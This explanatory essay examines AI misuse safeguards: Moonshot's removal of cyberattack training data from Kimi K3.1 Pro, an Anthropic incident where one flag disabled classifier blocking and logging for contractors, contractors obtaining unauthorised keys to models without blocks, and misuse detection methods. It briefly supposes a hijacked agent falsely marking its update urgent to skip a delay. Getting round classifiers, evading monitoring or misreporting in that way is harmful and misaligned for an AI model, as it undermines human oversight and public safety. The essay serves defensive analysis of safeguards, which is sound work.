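The Chinese company Moonshot used a pathway-specific safeguard on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it introduced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by November 4. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws gave these results:

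| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This isn't surprising, because exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding of software as fixing one, and Moonshot AI was trying to make the model better at coding. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

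Whether the cuts succeeded depends on the claim they were meant to support. They do little to support a claim that the model can't help someone break into a company. Assuming each exploit's chance of working is independent, they lower an attacker's success rate only from 99% to 96% when the attacker needs just one of two exploits to work. They help more when the attack needs five exploits in a row, lowering the rate from 61% to 35%. But Moonshot's aim was narrower, and the cuts succeeded by its own test, because without them K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model.

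Developing exploits is also only one part of an attack. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI adds more risk across the whole attack than through exploit development alone, because attackers can work faster and more widely with fewer resources. A model that is slightly worse at developing exploits could still help with the other parts of an attack.

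Publishing the weights rules out most of the general safeguards. Moonshot can't monitor how people use their own copies or withdraw those copies, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. Safeguards inside the model are nearly all Moonshot has left, so it has good reason to use them even if they reduce the risk only modestly.

CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and the UK's AISI found that K3's other safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. K3 was therefore limited more by its ability than by its safeguards, and K3.1 Pro is considerably more capable.

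### A filter with a way around it

Anthropic built its biological-weapon classifiers for a named pathway, in which someone asks a model for help with a weapon and the model gives it. Its May 2025 plan described classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time, and more powerful ones that check for attempts to bypass the blocks. The plan also allowed some users to use models without the blocks.

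The gap the company disclosed in August 2026 arose on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that a flag meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. About 50,000 people had access without these safeguards between May 2025 and April 2026, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that could have screened out a would-be attacker.

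If blocking misses 1% of dangerous requests and logging independently misses 10% of those, 0.1% go through unnoticed. If a single switch turns off both for 1% of the requests, the figure rises to about 1.1%, and an attacker who knew about the switch would send only requests that trigger it. A company that relies on detection as a backup for a narrow block therefore has to make sure one error can't disable both.

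Anthropic could investigate because the raw transcripts still existed. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a sample of 30 with no bad transcripts is still consistent with about 36 bad ones among the 378. Those exercises would also have been a good place for an attacker to hide, since the attacker could probably have got a job as a tester at one of Anthropic's vendors, as Anthropic acknowledges.

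Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz doubts that short conversations are so safe, since someone stuck on a single problem may need only one answer. He also thinks that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead. Anthropic hadn't considered the feedback platforms in its February report. It now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low", and thinks similar unknown gaps are more likely.

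A daily check could have found the problem much sooner. Each day, the company could send a harmless test request through every route to the model and confirm that the classifier blocks it, as it should. This would detect a failure to block whatever the cause, but only on routes that someone remembered to include.

A few contractors also found a second way around the classifiers. They exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological blocks for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Withdrawing access is a general safeguard that worked quickly here, but only after the route had been open for several weeks.

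### The cost of broad limits

Broadening a block can leave fewer ways around it, but it also restricts legitimate users more. Claude Fable 5 hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development for now, and that the company plans to give trusted users access. Anthropic is trying to stop a specific pathway, but weapon-makers and medical researchers ask some of the same questions, so even a safeguard against a named pathway can greatly restrict legitimate work.

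The update company's delay has a similar drawback. If a security fix takes three days to reach everyone, attackers have that long to exploit the flaw on machines still waiting for it. The company could let urgent fixes skip the delay, but then a saboteur or a hijacked agent would have a reason to mark its update as urgent.

Detection usually interferes less with legitimate work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after it responds, including what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures compare one AI judgement with another, so they don't account for misuse that both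 missed. Stronger evidence is that the method, in use since June, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends asking whether each action is allowed and what outcome the sequence of actions is working towards.

### Harm that can't be undone

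Detection, rollback and recovery usually act after the harm has begun. That's often acceptable for crashed machines, which the update company can restore, but not for stolen customer data or for advice that gives someone the missing step towards a weapon. Flagging the conversation a minute later may help the police, but the person will still have the answer. In such cases, a narrow block at a necessary step may be the best safeguard available, even if some people will find a way around it.

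Some general safeguards act before the harm occurs. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works whether the buyer learned what to order from an AI model or a textbook. The update company can block its agent's access to customers' data. The agent can't leak data it has no way to reach, whether through sabotage, a mistake, hijacking or a cause nobody has listed. This restriction barely reduces the agent's usefulness if it only writes updates, but reduces it much more if customers also want the agent to investigate faults on their machines.
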